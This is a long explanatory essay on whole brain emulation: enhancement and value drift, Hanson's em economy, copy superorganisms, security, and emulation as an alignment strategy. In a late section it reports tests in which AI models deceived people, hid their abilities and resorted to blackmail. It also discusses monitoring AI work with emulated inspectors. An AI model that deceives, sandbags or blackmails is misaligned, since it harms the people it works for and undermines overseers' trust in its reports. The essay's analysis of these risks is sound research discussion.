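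This only works if the operators can measure values, which is probably harder than measuring ability. Hanson expects emulations in strange situations to suspect a test and be especially loyal and reliable as a result, so staged temptations would be a poor guide to how a copy behaves when nobody is watching. Shulman would add direct observation of the emulation's software. In principle that is a big advantage over interviewing a living person, but it requires a theory of how neurons represent loyalty or kindness, which nobody has.

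Some drift happens without any edits. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson argues that the norms of modern human cultures drift much faster than they did centuries ago, with weaker selection to correct them and less variety between cultures. A community copied from a few people would have even less variety. If the chemist's copies all slowly came to despise outsiders, perhaps none of them would find it odd.

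Emulations might also change their own values on purpose. *Technology will destroy human nature* lists unmodifiable desires among the human traits that technology could remove. Today a person who wants to stop loving chemistry mostly can't decide to. If an emulated chemist could, each change might seem reasonable when she made it, but the final result might still horrify the woman who was scanned. If every version accepts a successor that keeps 95% of what she values, as little as 36% of the original values might remain after 20 versions.

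### The copies that fail

In the example with 1,000 copies a round, about 950 come out worse than before, so ten rounds would create about 9,500 impaired versions of the chemist. Some would only be a bit slow, but others might be confused, terrified or psychotic, and if emulations are conscious, they would experience these states.

Yudkowsky raised this objection in 2008, after Hanson described firms trying out shortcuts on emulations and checking that they stayed sane. Yudkowsky said an economist should at least mention when a company's plan involves "torture and murder". Hanson answered that he didn't find it obviously unethical to experiment on a willing volunteer or on oneself.

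Consent carries some weight here. The chemist could read about the risks and agree before being copied, so every copy would remember agreeing. But she can't know what it is like to be the copy that fails, and that copy could withdraw only if the operators let her. An emulated volunteer would need the same right to leave as a volunteer in a drug trial, and there would have to be a way to stop a copy that is too damaged to ask.

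People who think of each copy as the same person may mind less about stopping one. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. On the first view, stopping a failed copy after an hour might be like forgetting a bad evening. This wouldn't excuse the suffering during that hour, because pain still hurts even if the person later forgets it.

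The operators could reduce the harm by first trying each change on a partial emulation, such as a model of the regions that store memories, and dropping the change if the circuits stopped working. They could stop a copy at the first sign of distress. They could also pause failed copies and store them, in case someone later learns how to repair them. Storing 9,500 copies on hard disks at about $16,000 each per year would cost about $150 million a year, less than running the chemist for six months.

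Stopping tests early would limit the copies' suffering but miss any madness that takes years to develop. The most careful search would therefore also cause the longest suffering. Testing a thousand copies for a week each adds up to 19 years of experience, but it would not reveal problems that appear after the first week.

The search would also affect who volunteers. Many people would refuse to create thousands of damaged versions of themselves, and the first scans will probably attract people who are comfortable with extreme risk. Enhancement might therefore start with someone unusually bold and not very squeamish, even though the work calls for caution.

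### Would the safeguards work?

One safeguard is to leave a long time between rounds of enhancement. An improved chemist could spend twenty subjective years studying her own brain and working out how to make the next change with less drift. At 1,000 times human speed, this would delay the next round by only about a week. The pause helps if greater intelligence makes her better at spotting changes in her values, but not if her values have already drifted and she is happy with the result. Twenty years of experience would also change her further.

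Another approach is to have each version check the next. Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate includes Shulman's proposal that earlier versions test how learning and modification affect later ones, and that operators regularly return copies to saved states. An earlier version is a good judge because she still has the original values, but she may not be clever enough to catch a smarter successor who is hiding something. A later version could understand the successor better but might share her flaws. Using both would be safer, along with copies of other people who had never been through the programme.

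The operators could also restart the unmodified chemist from the original scan before every round and ask her to judge the newest version. That would prevent a gradual drift in which each version approves of a slightly different successor. They could also save each useful change as a setting and apply the full list to a fresh copy of the original, so that no experience from the testing carried over. Reapplying settings works for changes that take effect at once, such as a different dopamine level, but not for changes that help only after years of learning, because the learning is part of the improvement.

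Stopping early is the simplest safeguard. In the example, three rounds gain 1.4 standard deviations with less than a third of the systematic drift of ten rounds, but they produce about 2,850 impaired copies. Picking the best of 1,000 people to scan gains more than twice as much and harms nobody. It therefore makes sense to scan exceptional people, start their emulations from their best states, teach them well, and only then consider a few rounds of changes within the normal human range.

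Operators would have to be able to stop, though. If a rival's chemist gets a little more productive every month, an operator who pauses for safety loses business. Shulman warns that competition could force emulations to adopt changes that raise productivity but also the risk of insanity or altered values. These safeguards take time or computing power, so operators are most likely to use them if they have a comfortable lead or an agreement that binds their rivals.

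## What would the world look like if fast emulated people came first?

If AI built from scratch stalls or governments halt it, emulated people could arrive while employers still need human abilities. Hanson's *The Age of Em* gives the most detailed account of what would follow. In his forecast, the era lasts a year or two of clock time, typical minds run at about 1,000 times human speed, the economy doubles every few weeks, and wages fall to roughly the cost of computer hardware.

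### Why wages would fall

Hanson first made the argument about wages in his 1994 essay for Extropy, using an emulated contract lawyer as the example. A lender offers her the money to make a copy of herself, which would start life with no assets and a debt for its own hardware. She agrees because, as long as lawyers earn much more than the hardware costs, the copy can repay the loan and still find life worth living. Lenders keep making the offer, and the growing supply of lawyers lowers fees until they reach the least she will work for. Fees would fall this far even if most lawyers refused to copy themselves, because one willing lawyer can supply the whole market.

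In the book, Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs, almost all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. The copies of one person, which he calls a "clan", would work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. He doesn't think they would be miserable, since a poor emulation need not be hungry, ill or dirty and can relax in a beautiful virtual world.

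None of this happens until emulations are cheaper than people. On today's chips, an hour of the chemist's subjective time costs about $40,000, or 800 times the $50 an hour that a living chemist costs. If hardware costs halved every two years, closing that gap would take about 19 years. For much of that time, emulated people could be rare and expensive specialists, and the public could get used to them. A later start would shorten this period. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that if politics delayed emulation, computers would be cheaper when it arrived, making the change more sudden and giving the first people scanned a bigger advantage over everyone else.

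### Why the economy would grow so fast

Hanson thinks growth has always depended on whichever input people couldn't increase quickly. Farmers could have more children but couldn't make more good land. Industrial economies can build machines quickly but have to wait about two decades for each new worker, as *Brain emulation economies* (2015) explains. In a common textbook model, output is

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

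where K is machines and buildings and L is labour. Doubling K alone raises output by only 26%, but doubling K and L together doubles it. If factories can make workers as quickly as they make machines, the economy can grow about as fast as its factories can reproduce themselves. Speed matters much less in this argument, because a faster worker costs proportionally more.

To estimate how fast factories could copy themselves, Hanson looks at how long machine shops take to produce equipment equal to their own. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* on the blog Slate Star Codex, Hanson's figure is one to three months. Hanson also cites a 3D printer that can print half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks.

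Hanson's other estimate comes from history. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers and every 1,000 years among farmers, and it now doubles about every 15 years. In an essay quoted by Econlib (2008), he says a similar jump would speed growth up by 60 to 250 times and give a doubling time of a week to a month. However, dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. The estimate also extrapolates from only two past transitions, which is a small sample.

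The economist Bryan Caplan, in his review for Econlib, calls this forecast the book's "single craziest claim". He thinks zoning rules, scarce resources and any task that emulations do badly would slow growth, and says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson replied that the same argument would have ruled out farming and industry. Caplan answered at Econlib (2016) that doubling output every month means overcoming bottlenecks ever faster, and that almost no economist who studies growth would find such growth plausible.

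Caplan's scepticism doesn't show where growth would stop, but more recent estimates suggest that Hanson has factories reproducing themselves too quickly. In *The industrial explosion*, the research organisation Forethought estimates that fully automated factories using current physical technology could reproduce themselves about once a year, and it expects doubling times of days or weeks only with nanotechnology. Even a printer that makes its own parts needs metal, electricity and chips from elsewhere, and the factories that make advanced chips, which emulations need most, take years to build. Doubling every year would still be 15 times faster than today's growth.

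The cost of each worker matters as much as the speed of the factories. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) estimates that the hardware for a digital worker would cost about $15,000 if its software were as efficient as a human brain. A worker producing $100,000 a year would pay for that hardware in about two months. But the chemist needs about 20,000 chips, which would cost $500 million at $25,000 each. At the same output, she would take 5,000 years to pay for them.

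Energy is the other constraint. At the best measured efficiency, a million emulations running at human speed would use nearly two-thirds of the world's electricity. Hanson imagines communities of about a trillion. At the same efficiency, a community that size would need more than ten times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so his economy depends on hardware thousands of times more efficient than today's.

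Suppose there are 1,000 emulated people at first and their number doubles with the economy. They would outnumber the 8 billion living humans after 23 doublings. That would take just under two years on Hanson's schedule, in which the economy doubles every month, and 23 years on Forethought's, in which it doubles every year.

### What would happen to ordinary people?

Living people couldn't compete for wages with emulations that cost almost nothing to run, so they would have to live on what they owned. *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) describes them living comfortably on their investments, outside emulation cities that would probably be toxic to them. If investments kept pace with an economy that doubled monthly, $10,000 would grow to about $41 million in a year. Caplan therefore rejects Hanson's description of humans as "marginalized", comparing them to shareholders, who don't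 feel dominated by a company's staff.

The comparison leaves out people with no shares. Someone who lives from one pay cheque to the next would lose that income and gain nothing from the boom. In 1994 Hanson advised people to diversify their savings and suggested that governments tax emulations to compensate those who lost out, though he admitted that politicians often fail to make such deals.

The owners might not keep their wealth either. Hanson hopes that emulations would respect human property because they would rely on the same courts and banks, much as workers today don't rob pensioners. Caplan objects that this has to hold for a very long time. He calculates that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance per calendar year would be about 40%, which implies about 100 generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed, a year contains only 40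 generations of 25 years, so the risk would be about 18%. That is still very high, although the 0.5% is Caplan's illustrative number. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and not a guarantee.

Caplan suspects that emulations would be too docile to revolt, because employers would copy the most obedient workers they could find. He also thinks employers could motivate them with threats. Hanson had argued that pain is a poor way to motivate creative people and that hardly any advanced industry uses it. Caplan replied that modern workers can quit, but Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and they built a bomb quickly. Employers would also know exactly how much each copy could do, so they could punish slacking without punishing bad luck.

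Alexander thinks employers might not need threats, because an operator who could stimulate the reward centres of an emulated brain could make the chemist want nothing except the task in front of her. He also expects emulated workers to receive constant doses of simulated stimulants, though the drug trials make that less worrying. Controlling a worker's rewards is more dangerous, because it might require only a crude change to one part of the brain and the worker might never object.

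If all this happened, it would be hard to say whom the economy was for. When a commenter on Caplan's review asked what the emulations would produce, Hanson answered that they would mostly produce what they need to survive, such as computers, energy and cooling. Alexander imagines this going further, until companies with no human workers, owners or customers trade only with each other.

### Copies that act as one

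In Hanson's scenario, emulations mostly compete under ordinary laws of property and contract. Shulman thinks they could lose to what he calls a superorganism, a group of related emulations who are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. The most likely members are copies of one person who don't regard the end of a single copy as a death.

Suppose hardware for one emulation rents for $1.00 an hour and an ordinary emulation earns $1.05. The members of a superorganism let fresh copies replace them whenever they tire, so each earns $1.50. The superorganism keeps adding members until its demand for hardware pushes the rent above $1.05, and then ordinary emulations can't afford to run. Even a small advantage is enough to cause this when wages are close to the cost of survival.

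Superorganisms could also profit from improvements that other groups would struggle to protect. If a company makes the chemist more productive and sells copies of her, buyers could make more copies illegally, or she could copy herself until the price collapsed. Members of a superorganism would limit their own numbers for the sake of the group, without legal enforcement.

Governments could use the same loyalty. Shulman describes a police force, an army and a civil service staffed by copies from one saved state. The copies return to that state after short periods of work, so their loyalties never drift. There could be one such copy for every other resident. A government like this could enforce a liberal constitution or run a dictatorship that nobody inside could overthrow.

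He also suggests that rival superorganisms could enforce treaties with joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side. The inspectors could look everywhere but send only short public messages, and resetting them regularly to saved states would stop them from passing on secrets. If enough groups joined, they would form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making power at the highest level in the world.

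The opposite outcome is war. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its rival but would lose 90% of its own people in the retaliation. Ordinary people would be horrified, but a superorganism might see the loss as temporary because its population could recover in little more than three doublings. On Hanson's schedule, that would take just over three months if enough factories survived.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that sharing values is difficult and often unnecessary. Families and small teams share values much more closely than nations do, which suggests that sharing them gets harder as groups grow. Copies that specialise in different jobs would learn different things, and nobody may know how to merge them again. If they instead keep returning to one saved state, they stop learning. Contracts can provide most of the benefits of shared values, since each emulation could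 agree, before being copied, to stop running when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

Hanson's reply works well for firms, which have to keep adapting to customers and rivals. It is less reassuring about governments. A guard or censor doesn't need to be inventive, and a regime that mostly wants to stay in power might accept slower growth in exchange for perfect loyalty.

Copying would also remove a practical limit on what rich people can do with their money. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley, a computer scientist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, pointed out that a billionaire who manages people badly will usually build a bad organisation today. An emulated billionaire could hire copies of himself, so 1,000 times the money could mean 1,000 times the capacity.

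### Theft and first strikes

An emulation could run on any computer powerful enough, so computer security would affect nearly everything else. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could keep control of their processors, but more likely to destabilise world politics if attackers could easily steal processing power. A group that captured a data centre could load its own copies and immediately have a workforce or an army of hackers.

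For emulated people, having a copy of themselves stolen would be worse than losing hardware. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole a single copy of someone might enslave millions of copies in hidden places. He thought some emulations might therefore prefer physical bodies whose skulls destroy their contents if anyone breaks in.

The first emulations would be hard to steal because they would be so large. The chemist's 5.4 petabytes would take five days to copy over a link carrying 100 gigabits a second, and a thief would then need tens of thousands of chips to run her. This protection would disappear as storage, networks and chips got cheaper.

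Eckersley and Sandberg therefore think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, when slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If computing became 100 times cheaper before anyone scanned a human brain, the money that would now run one emulated chemist at human speed would run 100 copies of her from the first day. They suggest more tentatively that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them might help too, because more emulations would exist at the start. They also favour open research and software, but only if defenders can keep computers secure. If computers are always easy to break into, openness could make things worse.

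Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that groups of emulations who feared each other might have reason to attack first, and that the fighting could then escalate in unplanned ways. High speed would make this worse, because a rival running at 1,000 times human speed has nearly three subjective years to prepare in a single day. A human government that waited overnight for better information might act too late. Eckersley also thought that, even without fighting, the emulations most eager to copy themselves might eventually own everything.

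### Could one society last for billions of years?

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, uses the term "digital people" for a broader group that includes emulations. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, he agrees with Hanson that copying workers could make the economy double every year or even every month. He is more interested in the later possibility of "lock-in," in which a society of digital people becomes stable and stays much the same for billions of years.

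Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, argues that digital people could avoid most of what keeps societies changing today: rulers age and die, populations grow and move, and natural disasters upset plans. A dictator could keep backups, and officials like Shulman's would never grow disillusioned. Competition from other societies might still force change, so lock-in is most plausible if one power already controls everything. Karnofsky calls the argument "pretty hand-wavy" and acknowledges that no detailed technical report supports it.

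A dictatorship would also struggle to last for billions of years, for the reasons in Hanson's reply to Shulman. Officials who are repeatedly reset to a saved state can't learn to deal with anything new, and officials who learn may change their minds. A dictatorship could keep a few advisers who learn and many guards who don't, but it would have to trust the advisers. A regime that lasts a calendar century seems much more plausible than one that lasts a billion years, but at 1,000 times human speed, that century would be 100,000 years for the people living under it.

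### What would people owe to minds that live faster?

If emulations are conscious, the number of years they experience matters morally. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much someone gains from a longer life. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed who is abused for one day of clock time would experience about 2.7 years of abuse. If a court took a year to hear her complaint, she would experience a wait of 1,000 years.

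Fast or cheap minds could also have very strong claims on resources. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. They imagine that a year of life for a digital mind costs as much as a day for a human. In that case, if a government gave out aid according to need, nearly all of it would go to digital minds. An equal basic income would fail too, because the digital population could grow so fast that each share became too small for a human to live on.

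At present, living people have the stronger claim on public money, because running the emulated chemist costs about $350 million per subjective year, enough to support thousands of them. Her claim would overtake theirs only after hardware became roughly 10,000 times cheaper. Speeding her up also wouldn't be a better use of money than running several slower copies, because a subjective year costs about the same either way. Speed would matter more to anyone who thinks we owe more to people who already exist than to people we could create, since it gives her more life instead of giving life to somebody else.

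Votes raise a similar problem. If every copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies would win. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person might have to share one vote among their copies, and point out that we would want the same rule for ordinary humans if they could duplicate themselves. Hanson thinks votes weighted by speed could work, but would require intrusive monitoring. Weighting by speed would give a person running at 1,000 times human speed as much say as 1,000 people at human speed, so ordinary humans would soon be outvoted.

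Shulman and Bostrom argue that humans and digital minds could both do very well out of a compromise. Suppose digital minds got 99.99% of all resources and humans got 0.01%. Someone who cared only about total well-being would consider this almost as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans might still get more than 90% of what they could want, because the economy would be so much richer. But the deal would be hard to maintain once humans were a tiny, slow-thinking minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, among other things, creating digital minds that want to uphold it, though they doubt whether it is fair to design a mind's preferences so that it consents.

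Emulations could also object to being run slowly. A Gizmodo article quoting Sandberg raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to run in real time. If her operators slowed the chemist to a thousandth of human speed to save money, she would notice no change in herself, but her living friends would grow old in what felt to her like a few weeks.

### How soon would AI built from scratch follow?

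Hanson once expected the wait between emulation and AI built from scratch to be short in calendar time but to feel long to emulations. In *Researcher returns diminish*, he assumed that at past rates AI needed about three more centuries, or twenty doublings of the economy, to match people. If emulations arrived halfway and the economy then doubled monthly, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months. Typical emulations would experience those months as at least ten centuries. He also argued that a huge team of fast researchers could not skip this wait. A million researchers at a million times human speed would cost as much as a trillion at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously first.

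The post has aged badly, as one reader commented. If emulations came first now, it would most likely be during a freeze on AI, so the timing of AI would depend largely on how long the freeze lasted. The hardware for AI would already exist. A thousand emulated chemists at human speed would need 20 million chips, 200 times as many as the Colossus cluster has, and anyone who could afford those could also afford enormous AI training runs. Salamon similarly says that whole brain emulation is "not a stable resting point".

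Suppose AI needed another five years of research at today's pace after the freeze ended, with 80% of that time spent thinking and 20% waiting for experiments. If emulated researchers did all the thinking at three times human speed, the five years would shrink to about 2.3. At 1,000 times human speed, the research would take one year, because the experiments would still take that long. Greatly enhanced researchers might need fewer experiments. If they needed half as much thinking and half as many experiments, the research would take about 14 months at three times human speed and six months at 1,000 times.

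Speed also determines how quickly emulations could be enhanced. The ten rounds of five-year tests that take 18 days at 1,000 times human speed would take about 17 calendar years at three times human speed. The table combines these estimates and assumes that emulations are cheap enough to copy widely and that the economy doubles about once a year.

| Speed and enhancement | Who holds power | How long humans have to respond | AI built from scratch, once a freeze ends |
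|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 times human speed, slight enhancement | Governments and companies that own the chips | Many years, since emulated people think little faster than the officials who regulate them | About two years |
| About 1,000 times human speed, slight enhancement | The largest clans and the owners of their hardware; other humans may keep wealth but can't supervise | Months, during which emulated politics moves on by centuries | About a year |
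| About 3 times human speed, large enhancement | Whoever controls the best version, though outsiders have time to inspect it | A decade or more, because each round of tests takes 20 months | About a year |
| About 1,000 times human speed, large enhancement | The first group to finish, perhaps copies of one person | Weeks | About six months, if that group wants it |

The third case is the least likely to last. AI could arrive within about two years of a freeze ending, so slow, greatly enhanced emulations that needed 17 years of testing could come first only if the freeze held for most of that time. In the fourth case, the enhanced group might be powerful enough to decide whether the freeze ended.

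Governments could keep the world nearer the first case by limiting how fast emulations run. This would be fairly easy to enforce at first, because one person running at 1,000 times human speed on today's hardware would draw 2.2 gigawatts, which would be hard to hide. On hardware 1,000 times as efficient, the same person would draw 2.2 megawatts and could run in an ordinary office building.

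## Would emulations be a safer route to superhuman intelligence than AI built from scratch?

An emulated person would probably be a safer starting point for superhuman intelligence than a trained AI of equal ability, because the emulation would begin with human values and faults. But emulations would come late and be expensive, so they could help with the arrival of advanced AI only if governments halted AI development long enough to build them. Researchers disagree about how likely such a halt is and whether preparing for it would do more harm than good.

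### The case for copying people

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Many people in the field fear that AI will escape human control before they succeed, so they want to slow AI down or speed up alignment research. In 2023 David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who goes by davidad, proposed emulation as another option in a short talk. He thought his plan might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He then discussed it with Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work* (2023), a dialogue on the forum LessWrong. The dialogue's organiser says the appeal is that emulation would run alignment researchers faster instead of making them more productive.

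AI companies hope to get the same extra labour from AI. The case for uploads is that people would have better grounds for trusting a copied researcher. A network trained to predict the chemist's brain activity could match her on everything in its training data and still behave strangely in a new situation, because many different mechanisms can fit the same data. An emulation's builders start from the parts that cause her behaviour, so if they model those parts correctly, the emulation should react to a new situation as she would. It would also go wrong in ways people recognise, because colleagues know what exhaustion, envy or ambition look like in a person but not what the equivalents would look like in an alien mind.

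Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, suggests three uses for emulated people in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). They could do alignment research. They could also fill the jobs that AI would otherwise take, which would make it easier to ban AI built from scratch. Finally, operators might enhance one of them into a superintelligence that still had human values, if they could prevent value drift. A reader added that an AI could study an emulation to learn what people value, even if the emulation ran too slowly to be useful as a worker.

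### What Dalrymple's plan would cost

Dalrymple worked out the price of the scan during the dialogue:

- The brain and spinal cord take up about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expansion microscopy would swell the tissue 11-fold in each direction, to about 1.9 cubic metres.
- A light-sheet microscope images about 10,000 cubic micrometres a second, so the scan would take 1.9 × 10^14 microscope-seconds.
- Finishing within ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion.

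The whole project would take about 15 years and $500 billion. X-rays from a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator, could do the scan much faster. Dalrymple estimated that 300 beamlines at $10 million each could finish in the same ten years, for $3 billion, if engineers made the imaging ten times faster. But X-ray imaging can't distinguish the many proteins in a neuron's membrane, which determine how it responds to signals. The cheaper plan would work only if researchers could infer which proteins are present from the shapes of cells and synapses. Dalrymple estimated about a 70% chance that membrane proteins would block the plan.

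Newer estimates are lower. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a LessWrong memo whose author worked out many of the numbers with the AI model Claude, estimates that 16,000 microscopes, enough to scan a human brain in a year, would cost about $4 billion. The figure excludes tracing and assumes that someone can combine the sharpest existing tissue preparation with the fastest existing optics, which nobody has done.

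Learning was a weaker part of the plan than scanning. In the comments, Dalrymple wrote that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories, like the patient H.M., who could form no new long-term memories after brain surgery. Commenters considered the example of a mathematician who has won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If she were uploaded on her way into the exam without the plasticity needed for learning, she might still do well, because she did most of her learning in the months before. But she could never get good at a new field, and alignment research largely consists of working out things nobody knows yet.

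Dalrymple thought such copies might still be enough if hard problems can be split into small pieces, each solved by someone who remembers none of the others. This idea, called factored cognition, remains unproven, and AI has weakened the case for relying on it. One commenter pointed out in 2023 that GPT-4 could already apply existing knowledge to new questions about as well as people can. AI systems now carry out much longer tasks, so a researcher who forgets everything would have little to offer beyond being human. By 2023 Dalrymple had stopped pursuing uploading, partly because he doubted it would save the world even if plasticity were solved.

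Emulated researchers who could learn might also fail to solve alignment. One commenter thought that a community of alignment researchers could solve the problem in a hundred years, if it has a solution. Another guessed that the community would settle on "a plausible-sounding non-solution", and that only enhanced uploads could do better. At five times human speed, the upper limit for a 20,000-chip machine, the first emulations would need 20 calendar years to do a hundred years of work. Running a hundred of them for that long would cost about $700 billion.

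### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that emulated people would probably go on to build AI from scratch. Developing emulations first would therefore add a dangerous transition before the dangerous transition to AI, which he calls the "second transition". However, better-prepared people might be in charge when AI arrives.

A little arithmetic shows when that trade is worth making. Let p be the risk of disaster if living people build advanced AI without emulations, e the risk from the arrival of emulations, and q the risk when emulated people later build AI. Emulation is the safer route only if

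1 − (1 − e)(1 − q) < p

The numbers below are illustrative.

| Risk from AI without emulations (p) | Risk from emulations (e) | Emulations are worth it if the later AI risk (q) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Never |
| 20% | 5% | 16% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 10% | 44% |

The argument for emulations appeals most to people who are pessimistic about AI. If emulations carry a 10% risk of disaster themselves, someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of ending in disaster needs emulated researchers to lower that chance only slightly for the emulation route to be safer, while someone who puts it at 20% needs them to cut it nearly in half.

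There are good reasons to expect emulations to reduce the risk somewhat. An emulated inspector running at 1,000 times human speed could spend years of subjective time examining one day of an AI's work. She and her colleagues could all have passed the same character checks before being copied. But a reader of Byrnes's essay counted emulations among the well-meaning minds that could still invent a dangerous AI by accident because they weren't clever enough to guard against it. Rival groups of emulations would also be under pressure to build AI first.

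As of 2026, AI is so far ahead of emulation that there is little choice left about which comes first. The transition that emulations were supposed to make safer has already begun, so emulated people could at best take charge of its later stages, after a halt in AI development. That halt could collapse before they are ready, an added risk that the formula leaves out.

### Could the research itself make AI more dangerous?

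Before anyone emulates a whole person, researchers will be able to emulate a patch of cortex, a single neuron's behaviour over many hours, or a mouse. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay posted on the EA Forum and LessWrong, argues that these partial emulations are the real danger because they would contain some of what makes brains powerful without all of what makes people decent. AI developers could take the useful mechanism, enlarge it and train it for any purpose. On this view, solving 5% to 95% of the problem would do harm, and only a finished emulation would help.

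The essay rejects several ways of avoiding the problem. A secret project would have to keep many kinds of specialist quiet for years. A project could try to copy the brain without understanding it, but a tool that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece. Its builders would also fill gaps in their data by training the model until it performed well, which makes a model more capable but no more like the person. A project could leave out the brain's learning rules, the part most useful to AI developers, but the emulation would then behave accurately for only perhaps 30 seconds, which is roughly the kind of ability trained AI already has.

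Byrnes defends one part of emulation research, mapping the brain's connections. In his view, the cortex and a few other regions run general learning algorithms, while many separate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem produce innate drives such as hunger, fear and, he thinks, compassion. He wants researchers to understand the drives first, because anyone who understood only the learning algorithms could build a powerful AI without knowing how to make it care about people.

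A wiring map makes that order more likely. In the cortex, it mostly shows what one brain has learned and reveals little about how it learned. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, the wiring differs from circuit to circuit, so a map is much more informative. Byrnes says researchers now characterise about ten of the few thousand neuron groups in these regions each year. At that rate, the work would take centuries.

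In the comments on the essay, Byrnes agreed that a project aiming to emulate whole people would probably do harm, so the dispute is narrower than it looks. The essay's author doubts that even a brain map is safe, because someone could use a mouse connectome to help rebuild the mouse's cortex, enlarge it and train it. The author also distrusts anyone who offers to speed up AI a little in exchange for a lot of safety research, because past offers like this turned out badly. Byrnes replied that this history justifies suspicion, but that each project still needs to be examined. They disagree because the essay's author mainly wants to delay advanced AI for as long as possible, while Byrnes doubts that delay can last and wants to solve alignment in the time available.

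Another reader thought the leaks hardly mattered, because AI companies are advancing quickly without help from neuroscience. The 2026 memo supports this with a rough estimate. It attributes about 3% of AI progress to neuroscience and assumes that an extra $100 million would raise relevant neuroscience spending by about 7%, so the money would bring advanced AI forward by less than a day for each year until it arrives. But that estimate is based on the past, when neuroscience had no working models of learning. If the brain has abilities that AI lacks, a successful project would have to reproduce them in a computer before it had emulated a whole person.

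The essay's author also replied that if governments had stopped AI companies, emulation research could keep producing new AI algorithms under another name. So the leaks matter most during a halt, which is when emulations would be useful. They matter least while AI development continues, but emulations probably can't help then anyway.

### Would a copied person be more trustworthy than a trained model?

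An emulation keeps a person's values only if the copy is accurate, and small changes in brain chemistry can alter a personality. The 2026 memo notes that antidepressants change how people process emotions, benzodiazepine tranquillisers impair new memories, and changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. Moment-to-moment signalling between neurons looks sturdier, since people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still talk and reason. Mistakes in the learning rules would therefore probably do the most damage, according to the memo. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the same person after years on a strong drug, and one with worse errors might be "effectively drunk or insane".

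Her situation would be strange even if the model were perfect. She would know that the scan had killed her original body and that she could be copied or stopped at any time, and she might have more power than any human ever has. Nobody has evidence of how a kind and sensible person behaves under those conditions. One reader of the essay on net harm noted that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weakest members well, so enhanced emulations could be dangerous even without AI.

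It is also unclear who would volunteer. A commenter on the 2023 dialogue expected anyone willing to undergo a fatal scan to be "deeply atypical and potentially a dangerous fanatic". Others replied that sane people have flown in early aircraft and climbed mountains that killed most of those who tried, and that someone dying of cancer might gladly accept. These replies make it more plausible that sane volunteers exist, but the project would also need them to be good at alignment research.

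According to the memo, a trained model would be easier to inspect. Developers can read every value inside a language model, and they have put far more effort into testing it than anyone could put into the first emulations. But an emulation's operators could read every value too, and in neither case would the values alone show how the system thinks. A commenter on the net-harm essay remarked that researchers can see every activation in today's AI and still have no general theory of how it thinks. AI's advantage here comes mainly from developers' experience studying trained models, and it grows each year that nobody has an emulation to study.

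That experience has also turned up bad behaviour. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, the neuroscience entrepreneurs Marblestone and Payne cite tests in which AI models deceived people, hid their abilities and resorted to blackmail. They worry that training a model's outward behaviour may leave its hidden goals unchanged, as with a sociopath who learns to seem cooperative. A faithful copy of someone with a long record of honesty would be easier to trust than such a model, but an early, inaccurate copy would not be. Nobody could tell whether a copy was faithful without watching it for a long time.

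### An hour of emulated work against an hour of AI

An hour of emulated work would cost about $40,000 at human speed, or $8,000 if the same chips ran the emulation at five times human speed, according to the memo's estimates.

| Alternative | What it costs or provides | The emulation, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A senior office worker | $200 an hour | 40 to 200 times as expensive |
| AI writing a 2,000-word memo | A few cents | About a million times as expensive |
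| AI running on the same 20,000 chips | 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading model at once | One person, at up to five times human speed |

The memo comparison is the least fair, because it counts only the text of the final answer, and today's AI often does a lot of work before writing it. If the AI used ten million tokens, the word fragments companies use to price its output, the job would cost $100 to $300 at the memo's prices of $10 to $30 per million tokens. An emulated person taking three hours over the same job would still cost about $120,000, at least 400 times as much.

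There wouldn't be many emulated people either. The memo uses a forecast that AI computing power will equal about 40 million H100 chips by the end of 2026. All of it could run about 2,000 emulations, and 1% of it could run 20.

Cheaper chips would lower both prices but leave their ratio much the same. Distilling the emulation into a smaller network could narrow the gap. The memo cites an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that about 10^15 operations a second might be enough to match the brain's abilities, several hundred times less than an efficient emulation needs. But anyone who could match the brain with so little computation could probably build AI that needed even less, since a brain uses much of its processing for things like controlling a body. The memo concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with AI for ordinary thinking.

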